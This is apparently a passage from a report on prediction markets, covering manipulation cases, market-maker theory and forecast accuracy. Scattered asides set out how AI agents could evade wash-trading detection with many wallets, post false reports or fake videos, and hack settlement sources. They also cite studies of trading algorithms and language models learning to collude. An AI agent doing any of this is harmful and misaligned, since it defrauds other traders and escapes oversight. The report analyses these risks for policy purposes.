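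Wash trading was cheap while Polymarket charged no fees. Many traders also had a reason to do it, because they expected Polymarket to issue a crypto token and give it away according to past activity. Their main trading cost came from outsiders sometimes accepting orders meant for accomplices, and groups of wash traders typically lost money overall. At the 0.67% average fee that Sacra reported for mid-2026, $1 million of wash trades would cost roughly $6,700, but contracts on geopolitics were still free to trade.

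An agent could create thousands of wallets and vary the timing and size of their trades, which would defeat a simple search for repeated patterns. It would have more trouble disguising who trades with whom. To avoid detection by the network method, its wallets would have to trade regularly with outsiders, which means taking real risks.

### George Santos and the State of the Union

False statements can also move a price, and they are most convincing when made by the person who controls the event. In February 2026, Kalshi listed a contract on whether former congressman George Santos would attend the president's State of the Union address. Akin Gump's *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading* (2026) describes the CFTC's findings.

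| Date | What Santos posted | Effect on "Yes" | What Santos traded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–22 February | No relevant post described | None described | Bought "Yes" |
| 22 February | A question about which suit to wear to the address | Rose sharply | Sold all his "Yes" |
| 23 February | His trip was "a nightmare" and the address might be cancelled | Fell substantially | None described |
| 23 February, hours later | A video insisting he would attend | Rose | Began buying "No" about 40 minutes later |
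| 24 February | He was watching from an airport television | Fell, as "No" rose | Sold his "No" |

On 31 July, Santos agreed, without admitting wrongdoing, to pay $35,000, about half of it his trading profits and half a penalty, and accepted a three-year trading ban. His lawyer called the settlement a "practical resolution" that avoided costly litigation (Associated Press, *George Santos agrees to $35,000 settlement in federal probe over Kalshi trades*, 2026). The CFTC's order acknowledged his cooperation (Foley & Lardner, *CFTC Enforcement Brings Another Event Contracts Case*, 2026). A month later, Kalshi banned him for life (Neumeister, *‘I bet on myself. Literally’*, 2026).

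The Santos case was the CFTC's first manipulation case over a prediction market. Misappropriation did not apply, as with the candidate who traded on his own campaign, although an aide who learned that Santos's flight had been cancelled and secretly bet on it could have faced an ordinary insider trading charge. The agency instead relied on the part of Rule 180.1 that prohibits manipulative schemes, citing both Santos's influence over the event and his misleading statements. Since Santos settled, no court has tested this theory.

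Santos made his money mainly by changing what other people expected, though he could also have profited by changing the event itself. He sold both positions at a profit before settlement. Price manipulators usually have nobody to sell to, but Santos's posts persuaded other traders to follow him. The posts also left a public record that investigators could match to his trades.

An agent could write such posts and trade within seconds of publishing them. It could also run hundreds of accounts that repeat a false report, or make a convincing video of a politician at an airport. Getting traders to believe the report would be harder. They believed Santos because he knew his own plans, but Kalshi's markets barely reacted to the invented Median Strategies polls. However, traders only have to believe a false report until the manipulator sells, so a few minutes might be enough in a thin market.

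### The words at the end of Coinbase's earnings call

Changing an event can cost nothing. At the end of a call with investors on 30 October 2025, Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the crypto exchange Coinbase, said he had been following a prediction market on what the company would say. He then read out "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking, and Web3". Traders on Kalshi and Polymarket had bet about $84,000 on which words would be said. Armstrong said afterwards he had done it spontaneously, and there is no evidence that he had placed a bet.

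The contracts settled correctly, since he did say the words. Anyone who had researched Coinbase's business and bet that he would not mention them lost money because he said them as a joke.

A chief executive has little reason to manipulate such a market for profit. If "Yes" costs 10 cents and every 100 contracts bought raise the price by a cent, a buyer who controls the outcome can make at most about $4,050 by buying until the price reaches a dollar. That amount is trivial for Armstrong, but not for a speechwriter or a junior employee who drafts the closing remarks.

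*Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities* (Macey and Enriques, 2026) calls contracts that participants can influence in this way "corruption-prone" and compares them to a life insurance policy on a stranger, which gives its owner a reason to want the stranger dead. The CFTC has also warned that contracts on the actions of one person or a small group are easier to manipulate.

Agents would be most useful to manipulators for finding opportunities. An agent could read thousands of settlement rules, pick out events that a cheap action could change, and compare the cost of the action with the possible profit. It might then submit a question to a company's investor call that would be hard to answer without using a particular word, or hire a person to ask it. But agents would still be unable to change most events that attract large bets, such as elections and interest rate decisions,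 and they have no special ability to persuade a president to attend a speech.

### A suspicious temperature in Paris

A weather contract pays according to an official reading, so a manipulator can win by heating the thermometer. In April 2026 Météo-France, the French weather service, filed a complaint over suspected tampering with its temperature sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport. Polymarket used readings from that station to settle contracts on the day's highest temperature in Paris, and sudden jumps in the readings had caused bets on unlikely temperatures to win.

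The complaint is good evidence that the weather service took the possibility of tampering seriously, but it does not establish who interfered with the sensor or whether that person held the winning contracts. A trader could have profited from a faulty reading by luck, or by noticing the fault before anyone else.

An AI agent can find the weather station named in a contract and calculate how many degrees would change the result, but it needs a person to go there and tamper with the station. Exchanges can defend against this cheaply by settling on the median of several nearby stations. To move the median of five, a manipulator might have to tamper with as many as three.

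### The vote on Ukraine's minerals

When the source used to settle a market is ambiguous, someone has to decide what happened. On Polymarket's offshore venue, someone first proposes a result and backs it with a deposit, typically $750. If nobody challenges the proposal within about two hours, it becomes final. After repeated challenges, the question goes to a vote among holders of a crypto token called UMA, weighted by the number of tokens each has committed. Voters on the winning side earn rewards, and those on the losing side lose a small part of their tokens.

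The system relies on the truth being the easiest answer for strangers to agree on, so that each voter expects the others to choose it. But it pays voters only for matching the majority, so they have a financial reason to follow a very large holder who seems likely to vote the wrong way.

Polymarket users traded about $7 million on a contract on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Donald Trump before April 2025. In late March, with no deal signed, the price of "Yes" jumped from about 9 cents to nearly a dollar, and a vote by token holders settled the contract as "Yes". One large holder reportedly used three accounts to cast about 5 million tokens, or a quarter of the vote. Polymarket acknowledged that the result contradicted its clarification of the rules but refused refunds. The two governments did not sign an agreement until 30 April.

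Many traders called this theft. There is strong evidence that the settlement was wrong, but weaker evidence of a deliberate attack. The large holder had a quarter of the votes and needed at least a third of the rest to decide the result. Some of those other voters may have thought that public statements about an agreement were enough to settle the market as "Yes." Nobody has publicly shown that the large holder owned "Yes" contracts.

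Such an attack could be profitable because the attacker keeps the tokens afterward. If the attacker holds 5 million tokens worth $1 each and the scandal reduces their value by 5%, the attacker loses $250,000. Winning contracts bought at 9 cents earn 91 cents each, so about 275,000 of them, costing less than $25,000, would cover the loss. The attack fails if other large holders vote honestly or if the token's price falls much further.

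In August 2025, UMA began accepting proposals on Polymarket's contracts only from an approved list of addresses. This reduces careless or dishonest proposals but doesn't change who holds the votes.

An agent could look for contracts with ambiguous wording and flood the voters' discussion with persuasive arguments under different names. Extra wallets would not give it extra votes, since the system counts tokens, so it would still have to buy or borrow them.

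### An edit to a war map

Some of Polymarket's contracts on the war in Ukraine settle according to a map published by the Institute for the Study of War, a research group in Washington. In November 2025, shortly before a contract on the capture of the town of Myrnohrad settled, the map briefly showed a Russian advance there. The contract paid "Yes", and the advance then disappeared from the map.

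The institute confirmed that someone made an "unauthorized and unapproved edit" on the night of 15–16 November and that it removed the edit before the next day's work began. It did not say that the editor had a bet or worked for someone who did. The timing makes a link to betting plausible, especially since the false advance was in the place that mattered for the contract.

The person with editing rights needed perhaps a minute to make the change and risked losing their job. The map was corrected within hours, soon enough to protect its readers but not the losing traders. Delaying payment by a day or two, and checking whether the source has changed, would defeat a short-lived edit with little downside.

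An agent could monitor such a source continuously and buy contracts as soon as an edit appeared. To make the edit itself, it would need permission, a cooperative employee or a break-in. The incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 show that AI models can break into outside organizations, so an agent may be able to break into a poorly protected source. No known prediction market case has involved an AI doing this.

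### Whether trading algorithms learn to collude

Traders with the same private information can also distort a price by trading less than they otherwise would. Suppose "Yes" costs 40 cents and two such traders know that the event will happen. Every 1,000 contracts they buy raise the price by a cent, and for simplicity all their orders are filled together at the final price.

| Behavior | Contracts bought | Final price | Profit |
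|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 20,000 each | 80 cents | $4,000 each |
| Both hold back | 15,000 each | 70 cents | $4,500 each |
| One breaks ranks | 22,500 and 15,000 | 77.5 cents | About $5,060 and $3,375 |

Both agents do better by holding back, but the price then implies a 70% chance of an outcome they know is certain. Each would gain by defecting once, so the arrangement lasts only if they meet again and a defector expects some punishment.

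Pricing algorithms can learn to collude without being told to. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated sellers that set prices by trial and error. The programs could not send each other messages, but they learned to charge more than competitors normally would. When one cut its price, its rivals punished it, and then the programs gradually returned to the high price.

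*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) reports a similar pattern in simulated financial markets. Its informed traders used reinforcement learning, repeating actions that had earned more in the past. They came to trade less aggressively and earn more than they would have under competition, and prices reflected less of their information.

The trading algorithms reached this result in two ways. When there was little random trading, they could infer from the price that one of them had stopped holding back, and they learned to respond by trading aggressively for a while. When there was a lot of random trading, they could not detect this, but they all held back anyway. Aggressive trades sometimes lost a lot through bad luck, and every algorithm stopped trying them before learning that they were profitable on average. Dou and colleagues call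 this second mechanism "artificial stupidity", and it requires no threat of punishment.

These programs are much simpler than the AI agents in this report's earlier trials, and they learned over very long simulations. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested language models as sellers. The models also settled on prices above the competitive level, and seemingly harmless changes to their instructions affected how far above.

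Prediction markets make it harder for agents to collude in some ways. Each contract ends, and if agents hold a price down at 70 cents, any newcomer with the same information can buy and push it up. But agents that repeatedly trade the same kind of contract, such as weekly weather contracts, encounter each other many times. Many of them may also run on the same few models and make the same mistakes. US antitrust law generally requires evidence of an agreement between competitors, which would be hard to find if each principal had only told an agent to make a profit.

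## How private information enters a price, and what it costs other traders

An informed trader's profit is someone else's loss, often a market maker's. Market makers recover these losses by charging all their customers more, including those who never deal with an insider.

### What market makers charge for the risk

Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, worked out how large this charge must be. *Information thermodynamics of financial markets* (2020) gives a simplified version of their model for an asset that pays either 0 or 1, as an event contract does.

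In a simple example, a contract pays $1 if an event happens, and the event has a 50% chance of happening. Traders arrive one at a time, and each buys or sells one contract. A share m of them know the outcome, so they buy if the event will happen and sell if it won't. The others are equally likely to buy or sell. The market maker knows m but can't tell which traders are informed.

If the event will happen, the next trader buys with probability m + (1 − m)/2, which equals (1 + m)/2. If it won't, only uninformed traders buy, with probability (1 − m)/2. Since the two outcomes started out equally likely, a purchase raises the chance of the event to (1 + m)/2. A market maker who sells for less than that loses money on average, and competitors will undercut one who charges more. The same reasoning applies to sales, so the prices are:

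ask (the price at which others can buy) = (1 + m)/2

bid (the price at which others can sell) = (1 − m)/2.

| | 10% informed | 40% informed |
|---|---|---|
| Bid and ask | $0.45 and $0.55 | $0.30 and $0.70 |
| Average cost to an uninformed trader | 5 cents | 20 cents |
| Profit of an informed trader | 45 cents | 30 cents |
| Effect of one purchase on the odds | × 1.22 | × 2.33 |

If 10% of traders know the outcome, then for every 100 traders, the market maker sells an average of 5 contracts to informed buyers and 45 to uninformed buyers. It loses 45 cents on each contract sold to an informed buyer and gains 5 cents on each sold to an uninformed buyer, so its total loss and total gain are both $2.25.

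When a larger share of traders is informed, trading is more expensive, but each trade also reveals more. To raise the estimated probability of an event from 50% to at least 95%, purchases must outnumber sales by 15 when 10% of traders are informed, but only by 4 when 40% are. If the event will happen, this takes about 150 trades on average in the first case and 10 in the second. The gap between bid and ask then shrinks, because the informed traders have little left to reveal. A casual trader who waits may get a fairer price sooner in the market with more informed traders, as long as people keep trading there.

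Whether informed traders broke the law makes no difference to the market maker's losses. Glosten and Milgrom note that their "insiders" could simply be people who are good at analyzing public information. An agent that trades on a merger it inferred from flight records costs a market maker as much as one that trades on a leak from an employee.

### When the charge drives people away

So far, the uninformed traders have accepted any price. Suppose instead that the number of uninformed buyers falls steadily as the ask rises, from its normal level at 50 cents to none at a dollar, and that the number of uninformed sellers falls in the same way as the bid drops. The market maker then has fewer uninformed customers to recover its losses from, and the ask becomes 0.5 + 0.5m/(1 − m). If 10% of traders are informed, the ask is about 56 cents, barely higher than before. At 40% it is 83 cents instead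 of 70, and at 50% no price below a dollar covers the losses, so trading stops.

A market that closes this way tends to stay closed. Without trades, the informed traders' knowledge doesn't enter the price, so the next market maker faces the same danger. Glosten and Milgrom conclude that trading can't resume until the informed traders leave or their information comes out some other way.

Wide bid-ask gaps also exclude traders whose information gives them only a small advantage. Suppose an agent's research raises its estimate of an event's probability from 50% to 60%. If the ask is 55 cents, the agent buys and expects to make 5 cents. If the ask is 70 cents, it stays out and its research doesn't affect the price, while a trader who knows the event will happen still makes 30 cents. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) credits the economists Copeland and Galai with showing that informed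 traders stay out when their advantage is smaller than the cost of trading. Traders who know the outcome can therefore drive out those with useful but partial information, including many who paid to produce it.

In simulations described in *Market Informedness and Market-Maker Profitability* (2026), market makers' profits tended to rise with the share of informed trading. Adverse selection hurt them most when prices were far from the asset's true value, and they were less able to predict the next price movement when few traders were informed. The rise in profits may apply better to shares than to event contracts, because a contract can go from 17 cents to a dollar on one piece of news, leaving a market maker no time to close its position.

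In Glosten and Milgrom's model, traders deal in one contract at a time, but a real insider chooses how much to buy and when. *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) models a single insider who trades repeatedly. Samuel and colleagues explain that a lone insider in such models buys gradually to hide among uninformed traders, so the price takes time to reflect the secret. When several people know the same thing, they race to trade on it, and the price moves quickly. A secret in one principal's inbox should therefore enter the price slowly, while a pattern in public flight records could enter within minutes if a thousand agents are looking for it.

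### What happens when information gets cheaper

Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, argue that prices can't be perfectly informative when information is costly. If prices revealed everything that anyone knew, nobody would pay for research, because they could learn its results for free by looking at the price. But if nobody paid for research, prices wouldn't reflect its results, and the first person to pay for some could make a large profit.

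In their model, prices reveal only part of what informed traders know, because random changes in supply obscure the rest. Uninformed trading has the same effect on a prediction market. People keep buying information until the extra profit just covers its cost. Each new buyer reduces the others' profit by making the price more accurate and by leaving fewer uninformed traders for each informed one.

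The Glosten–Milgrom example gives a rough idea of how cheaper information leads to more informed traders. An informed trader in the example makes (1 − m)/2 on a contract, so more people will pay to become informed until that profit equals the cost of the information.

| Cost of information per contract traded | Share of traders informed | Bid and ask | Average cost to an uninformed trader |
|---|---|---|---|
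| 45 cents | 10% | $0.45 and $0.55 | 5 cents |
| 30 cents | 40% | $0.30 and $0.70 | 20 cents |
| 10 cents | 80% | $0.10 and $0.90 | 40 cents |

If AI cuts the cost of research from 45 cents to 30, prices become more informative and uninformed traders pay four times as much to trade. The last row is unrealistic, because few people would keep trading a contract worth 50 cents if each trade cost them 40.

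When uninformed traders leave, trading becomes more expensive for those who stay. If a market has 10 informed traders and 90 uninformed ones, and 75 of the uninformed traders leave, the informed share rises from 10% to 40%. The gap between bid and ask then widens from 10 cents to 40 cents, even though nobody has learned anything new. More uninformed traders may then leave, and the people who bought information can no longer earn back what they paid.

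Cheap information can also thin out a market by reducing disagreement among traders. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, people trade because they have different beliefs, and those beliefs differ little when information is so cheap that nearly everyone has it.

Uninformed traders seem to pay for accuracy on Polymarket. Macey and Enriques summarize a study by Gomez-Cram and colleagues in which about 3% of accounts were persistently skilled, trading in an average of 78 markets each. The crowd supplied about 70% of the volume and almost none of the information. Its losses matched the combined gains of skilled traders, market makers and lucky traders.

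Macey and Enriques are not very worried about casual bettors leaving, since a bettor who quits loses only some entertainment, whereas a saver driven out of the stock market loses a place to invest. But by their own account these bettors pay for the forecast, so the people who use it would also lose if the bettors left. Macey and Enriques would leave the problem to the exchanges, because exchanges depend on trading fees for their income. Kalshi and Polymarket do recognize the problem. According to Samuel and colleagues, the two companies warned the CFTC in comments that uninformed traders may withdraw if they think insiders are taking advantage of them.

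The damage will probably vary between markets. Many people bet on sport for fun and will put up with poor odds for years. Hardly anyone trades contracts on a minor regulator's decisions for fun, so a few well-informed agents could be enough to close those markets.

### How a subsidy can keep a market open

Glosten and Milgrom's market closes because the market maker must break even on every trade. Somebody who wants the forecast, such as a company or a government agency, could cover the market maker's losses instead. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) describes market scoring rules, which act as an automated market maker when many people trade and as a way to pay individuals for accurate estimates when few do.

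The most common version is the logarithmic market scoring rule. Let Y and N be the numbers of "Yes" and "No" contracts sold so far, and let b be a number that the sponsor chooses. The rule uses a cost function,

C = b × ln(e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b)),

and a trader pays the difference between C after the purchase and C before it. The price of the next tiny amount of "Yes" is

e^(Y/b) ÷ (e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b)).

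With a larger b, traders have to buy more contracts to move the price, and the sponsor can lose more. *Uniform-Loss Automated Market Making for Prediction Markets* (2026) gives the maximum loss as b × ln(n) for n outcomes, which assumes that all outcomes start at the same price. With two outcomes and b = 1,000, that is $693. According to *LOPMM* (2026), the sponsor's loss is b times the logarithm of the ratio of the winning outcome's closing price to its opening price. If "Yes" opens at 40 cents and wins, the loss can reach 1,000 × ln(1/0.40), or $916.

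Now take the trader from the earlier polling example, whose estimate rose from 40% to 72.7% after a positive poll. With b = 1,000 and the price at 40 cents, this trader again buys until the price is 72.7 cents. The purchase comes to about 1,386 contracts and costs $788, an average of 57 cents each. The trader makes $598 if the event happens and loses $788 if it doesn't. If 72.7% is the correct probability, the expected profit is

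0.727 × $598 − 0.273 × $788 ≈ $220.

*Budget Constraints in Prediction Markets* (2015) gives a general formula for this gain, which depends on how far the trader's estimate is from the starting price. A sponsor can use the formula to calculate how much research a subsidy will pay for. Averaged over positive and negative results, the poll is worth about $186 to the trader when b is 1,000. To make a $5,000 poll worth buying, the sponsor would have to set b to about 27,000 and risk losing almost $25,000.

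The sponsor pays the trader's expected $220, so the market doesn't need uninformed traders to provide it. *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets* (2016) points out that the sponsor's loss is limited even if every trader is perfectly informed. A subsidy can therefore sustain trading that adverse selection would otherwise end, especially on obscure or short-lived events where it would be impractical for market makers to quote prices all day. Companies including Ford and Google have used such markets internally.

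A market maker that tries to break even is cheaper, but one based on Glosten and Milgrom's model was slow to adapt when *Comparing Prediction Market Structures, With an Application to Market Making* (2010) tested it against the logarithmic rule. It performed well when its initial estimate was nearly right. The logarithmic rule adapted better, but its prices did not settle as well.

The sponsor pays only once for each piece of information, because its total loss depends on the opening and closing prices and not on the number of trades in between. Ten agents that find the same fact can together earn no more than one would have earned alone, and the first to trade can take nearly all of the profit. Under the formula, an agent receives the same payment whether it stole the fact or learned it from an expensive poll.

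### When trading combines everyone's information

A subsidy gives people a reason to trade, but their trades may still fail to combine what they know. *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders* (Ostrovsky, 2012) shows that whether they succeed depends on the contract. In its model, a fixed number of traders each know part of the truth and trade repeatedly. If the contract is "separable", its price always approaches the value the traders would calculate if they pooled their information. If it isn't, the price can fail to approach that value under some starting beliefs.

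A contract is separable if, whenever traders all agree on its expected value, none of them could learn more about it from the others. For example, a contract that pays $1 if two judges vote the same way is not separable when one clerk knows only the first judge's vote and another knows only the second's. If each vote is equally likely to be yes or no, each clerk puts the chance of a match at 50%, so neither trades at 50 cents and the price stays there, even though together they know the answer.

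A contract that pays only if both judges vote yes is separable. Its price starts at 25 cents. A clerk whose judge will vote yes buys until the price is 50 cents, and the other clerk infers the reason. If the second clerk's judge will also vote yes, that clerk pushes the price to a dollar. If not, the second clerk sells until the price is close to zero.

Ostrovsky's proof uses a hypothetical outsider who watches every trade and knows the traders' strategies. The outsider's beliefs must eventually settle. If they settled while the value was still uncertain, separability would mean that some trader could profit by moving the price, and no trader following a sensible strategy would pass up that profit.

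The matching contract's failure depends on each judge being exactly as likely to vote yes as no. If each judge instead has a 51% chance of voting yes, a clerk whose judge will vote yes puts the chance of a match at 51%, and a clerk whose judge will vote no puts it at 49%, so in theory the first trade reveals a vote. On a real exchange, a 3-cent gap between buying and selling prices would make that 1-cent advantage worthless, and neither clerk would trade.

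The traders in Ostrovsky's model also start with the same beliefs, care only about expected profit, and know how other traders' information leads to their trades. AI agents might not meet the last condition. In the earlier example of a contract that pays if both judges vote yes, if both will, the first clerk's agent buys until the price is 50 cents. But the second clerk's agent dismisses the purchase as random. Knowing only its own judge's vote, it calculates a 50% chance that the contract will pay, sees a price of 50 cents and does nothing. The price stays at 50 cents even though the contract is separable and the two agents together know that it will pay.

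Agents that can't plan ahead are less of a problem, because *Designing Informative Securities* (2012) extends the theorem to traders who think only about their current trade, as long as they interpret other trades correctly. Galanis found that language models couldn't plan across several rounds of trading and struggled with longer chains of reasoning about what others knew.

Agents may also count shared evidence more than once. Suppose the probability again starts at 40%, and three agents read the same report, which is right 80% of the time. The report justifies a price of 72.7 cents, but if each agent treats the others' purchases as independent evidence, the price reaches about 98 cents. The traders in Ostrovsky's model would know that all three had read the same report. More agents built on the same model would probably make the same mistake, so correcting the price would take a trader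 who reasons differently and has enough money to bet against them.

The theorem also doesn't cover facts that no trader has. If 50 agents all misread a settlement rule the same way, the price may accurately combine their views and still reflect the mistake.

Cheaper research can help traders overcome some of these failures. Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024), in *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition*, let the traders in Ostrovsky's model buy new information before each trade. They found that a small fall in the cost of information can abruptly change a market from one that might fail to combine its traders' information to one that is guaranteed to combine it, whereas a poll of the same traders would improve only gradually.

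That guarantee covers contracts that pay a different amount in every possible situation. Few event contracts do, because a "Yes" contract pays the same dollar in every situation where the event happens. If at least two situations lead to "Yes" and at least two to "No", as with the matching judges, Galanis and Mikhalishchev's results allow trading to fail at any information cost above zero. But when information is nearly free, little uncertainty should remain, because otherwise traders would find it worth buying more information.

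### What an earlier price is worth

A price that reflects a fact sooner is useful only if somebody can act on it in the extra time. Suppose an agent combines readings from ocean buoys and works out, a day before any official forecast, that a hurricane will probably hit a city. Its purchases push the price from 40 cents to 90, and residents who see the price have an extra day to leave. Another agent reads the official forecast one second after its release and buys before the market makers can withdraw their offers. The price makes the same jump and the agent earns the same profit, but residents gain too little time to help them leave.

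The agent with the buoy readings discovered something, while the faster agent was only the first to trade on a fact everyone was about to learn. Both profit, but the faster agent's profit is almost entirely a transfer from people whose offers were a second out of date.

That transfer also affects later traders. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* analyzes a market maker that can't change its prices during a short interval, so it has to set its bid and ask far enough apart to cover surprises in that time. Predictable changes don't require a wider gap. For example, a contract on whether an event will happen by 30 June usually loses value as the date approaches, so the market maker can lower both prices together. Other customers pay for the gap that covers surprises, even if they have no interest in speed.

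In the hours before the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize was announced, one contract on the winner rose from below 2% to well above 70%, and the Norwegian Nobel Institute began an inquiry into a possible leak. Macey and Enriques think that the market worked as it should and that any fault lay in how the institution protected its secret. The price did become more accurate, but the decision had already been made and the public was about to learn it, so it is hard to think of anything that people could do better by knowing a few hours early. Under a logarithmic rule with b = 1,000, a sponsor would have paid traders $3,555 for moving the price from 2% to 70%.

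Samuel and colleagues point out that insiders do not bear the research costs that trading profits are supposed to cover. An employee who sees a draft announcement at work has paid nothing for it, and the company would have written the announcement anyway. The only benefit in return for the employee's profit is earlier disclosure.

Lawful research can have the same limitation. If an agent infers a merger from flight records two weeks before the companies announce it, the public gains only two weeks' notice. That notice helps a shareholder who was about to sell too cheaply, but it may hurt the acquiring company, which could face a higher price or lose the deal.

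Early disclosure can also discourage discovery. Macey and Enriques explain that in the *Texas Gulf Sulphur* case, insiders bought the mining company's shares while it was still buying land around its ore. The insiders' trades could have alerted landowners, who would have raised their prices and reduced the company's reward for finding the ore. Macey and Enriques accept that contracts on specific corporate events could cause similar harm, though such contracts are still rare.

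An agent that only seeks profit has a reason to favor facts that are about to become public, even though these are often the facts where an earlier price helps other people least. A contract that returns 25% by tomorrow lets the agent's principal reinvest the money the next day, while one that returns 25% in a year ties the money up.

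## How accurate prediction markets are with insiders and AI agents in them

An early price is useful only if it is roughly right, which researchers can check by comparing prices with outcomes. On heavily traded questions, Kalshi and Polymarket prices have mostly matched or beaten polls and professional surveys. There is much less evidence on how AI agents affect accuracy, and the most detailed evidence comes from laboratory markets where agents trade only with one another.

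### Calibration and the Brier score

A market is well calibrated if contracts at 70 cents pay out about 70% of the time, contracts at 20 cents about 20% of the time, and so on. But a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still tell people very little. Suppose that four of ten events happen, and three forecasters made these predictions:

| Forecaster | Five events, of which four happen | Five events, of which none happen | Brier score |
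|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% each | 40% each | 0.240 |
| B | 80% each | 0% each | 0.080 |
| C | 95% each | 5% each | 0.093 |

A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but only B separates likely events from unlikely ones. C is overconfident, because events it gave a 95% chance happened 80% of the time, but it is still far more useful than A. The Brier score (the average squared gap between forecast and result) reflects both calibration and the ability to separate likely events from unlikely ones. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Scores can be compared only when they cover the same questions, because some events are much harder to predict.

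### Accuracy by topic, time and price

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, measured calibration in 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. For each topic and time before the market closed, Le fitted the equation

log odds of the event = a + b × log odds implied by the price.

If a is 0 and b is 1, the prices are calibrated. A slope b above 1 means that prices are too close to 50 cents, and a slope below 1 means that they are too extreme. These are some of the slopes for Kalshi:

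| Topic | Final hour | 12–24 hours before | 2 days to a week before | Over a month before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.74 |
| Crypto | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.91 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.89 | 1.07 | 0.96 |

If a is 0, a political contract priced at 70 cents a week before it closes has about an 83% chance of paying out, while a weather contract at 90 cents in the final hour has only about an 82% chance. The most reliable pattern is that political prices are too close to 50 cents, because it also appeared on Polymarket, where the slope for political contracts averaged 1.45. The smaller differences are less reliable, since Le estimates that roughly half of the variation in slopes could be noise.

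Le also compared trades of different sizes. In Kalshi's political markets, the slope was 1.19 for trades of a single contract and 1.74 for trades of more than 100, so the prices of large trades were less well calibrated. Le doesn't explain this result, and it was not robust on Polymarket. Large trades should carry more private information, which might lead one to expect better prices around them, but the result is compatible with informed trading because an informed trader buys when the price is wrong. An insider who pays 70 cents for a contract worth 83 makes calibration look worse at that moment, even if the purchase then improves the price.

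Something similar may explain why long shots do well in some markets and badly in others. Betting markets tend to overprice unlikely outcomes. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) found that in Polymarket trades up to March 2026, purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar if held to settlement, while purchases at 90 cents or more earned 0.8 cents. By contrast, the Anti-Corruption Data Collective found that 52% of long-shot bets in military markets won.

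The estimated 19.3-cent loss has a margin of error that includes zero. It also depends on the weighting. Long shots lost 6.3% when each contract counted equally, but gained 4.1% when each event (such as an election with a contract on every candidate) counted equally. For example, if one event has nine contracts that each lose 30% and another has a single contract that gains 60%, the average contract loses 21% but the average event gains 15%. Long shots on sport made money by both of the study's main measures, so "never buy long shots" would be a poor general rule for an agent.

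### Inflation, interest rates and growth

The best comparison with professional forecasters is in a Federal Reserve working paper, *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026). It combines Kalshi's contracts on different possible values of a statistic into one forecast. For example, if "above 4%" costs 40 cents and "above 4.25%" costs 22, traders put the chance of a result between 4% and 4.25% at 18%. It then compares Kalshi's median forecast on the day of each announcement with a standard benchmark. The figures below are average misses since 2022, in percentage points.

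| Statistic | Benchmark | Benchmark's error | Kalshi's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline inflation | Bloomberg survey | 0.081 | 0.063 |
| Core inflation | Bloomberg survey | 0.070 | 0.080 |
| Unemployment | Bloomberg survey | 0.109 | 0.107 |
| Federal funds rate | Futures prices | 0.010 | 0.000 |

Kalshi forecast headline inflation and the federal funds rate significantly better than the Bloomberg survey, though the inflation result is significant only at the 10% level. The interest rate result depends on one meeting, in September 2024, when Kalshi's traders correctly favored a half-point cut over a quarter-point one. Kalshi's traders can also read the Bloomberg survey before they trade, so they should do at least as well.

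The evidence is weaker for economic growth. Kalshi's forecast of 2025 GDP growth closely followed a New York Fed survey, but Diercks and colleagues' accuracy scores do not cover GDP. Kalshi's main advantage for GDP is that its forecast changes every day and shows a full range of outcomes, which no other market provided. Diercks and colleagues also found signs that prices slightly overstate the chances of high inflation and high unemployment, perhaps because some traders pay extra to insure against those outcomes.

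### Elections and company earnings

*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) found that prediction markets forecast the national result of the 2024 US presidential race better than every poll-based model it compared them with. In the state and Senate races, Kalshi also beat all the models. But it still forecast poorly in one state, where its Brier score of 0.281 was worse than answering 50% every day would have scored.

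The win is also less impressive than it looks from the number of contests. Trump carried all seven swing states, so a forecaster who leaned toward him for any reason would have beaten the others in all seven.

Two results from the same study favor the models. A trader who bet according to FiveThirtyEight's forecasts of which party would control the House would have made 32 cents per dollar at Kalshi's prices and 40 cents at Polymarket's. Both returns again depend on one outcome, no matter how many days the trader bet on it. Kalshi's markets on individual House districts, which ran for only six days, were also less accurate than the models. The study attributes this to low trading volume and the weak incentives that came with it.

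City AM's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* reports that markets correctly forecast 78% of company earnings outcomes, compared with 62% for analysts. Some of that advantage could come from insiders with early access to the results, like the KPMG employee who reportedly faces charges. But large companies usually beat analysts' published estimates, so if most of the contracts were on whether a company would beat those estimates, a forecaster who always answered "Yes" might also do well.

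### The few traders who make prices accurate

A small minority of traders seem to make most of the corrections to prices. *Price formation in field prediction markets* (Bossaerts, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for finding them from trading records alone. The method is based on Kyle's model of insider trading and is used to find traders whose purchases and sales add information to the price. Few participants qualified. According to Galanis's summary of the results, only these traders earned the profits that an informed trader should earn, and markets with them forecast better than markets without them.

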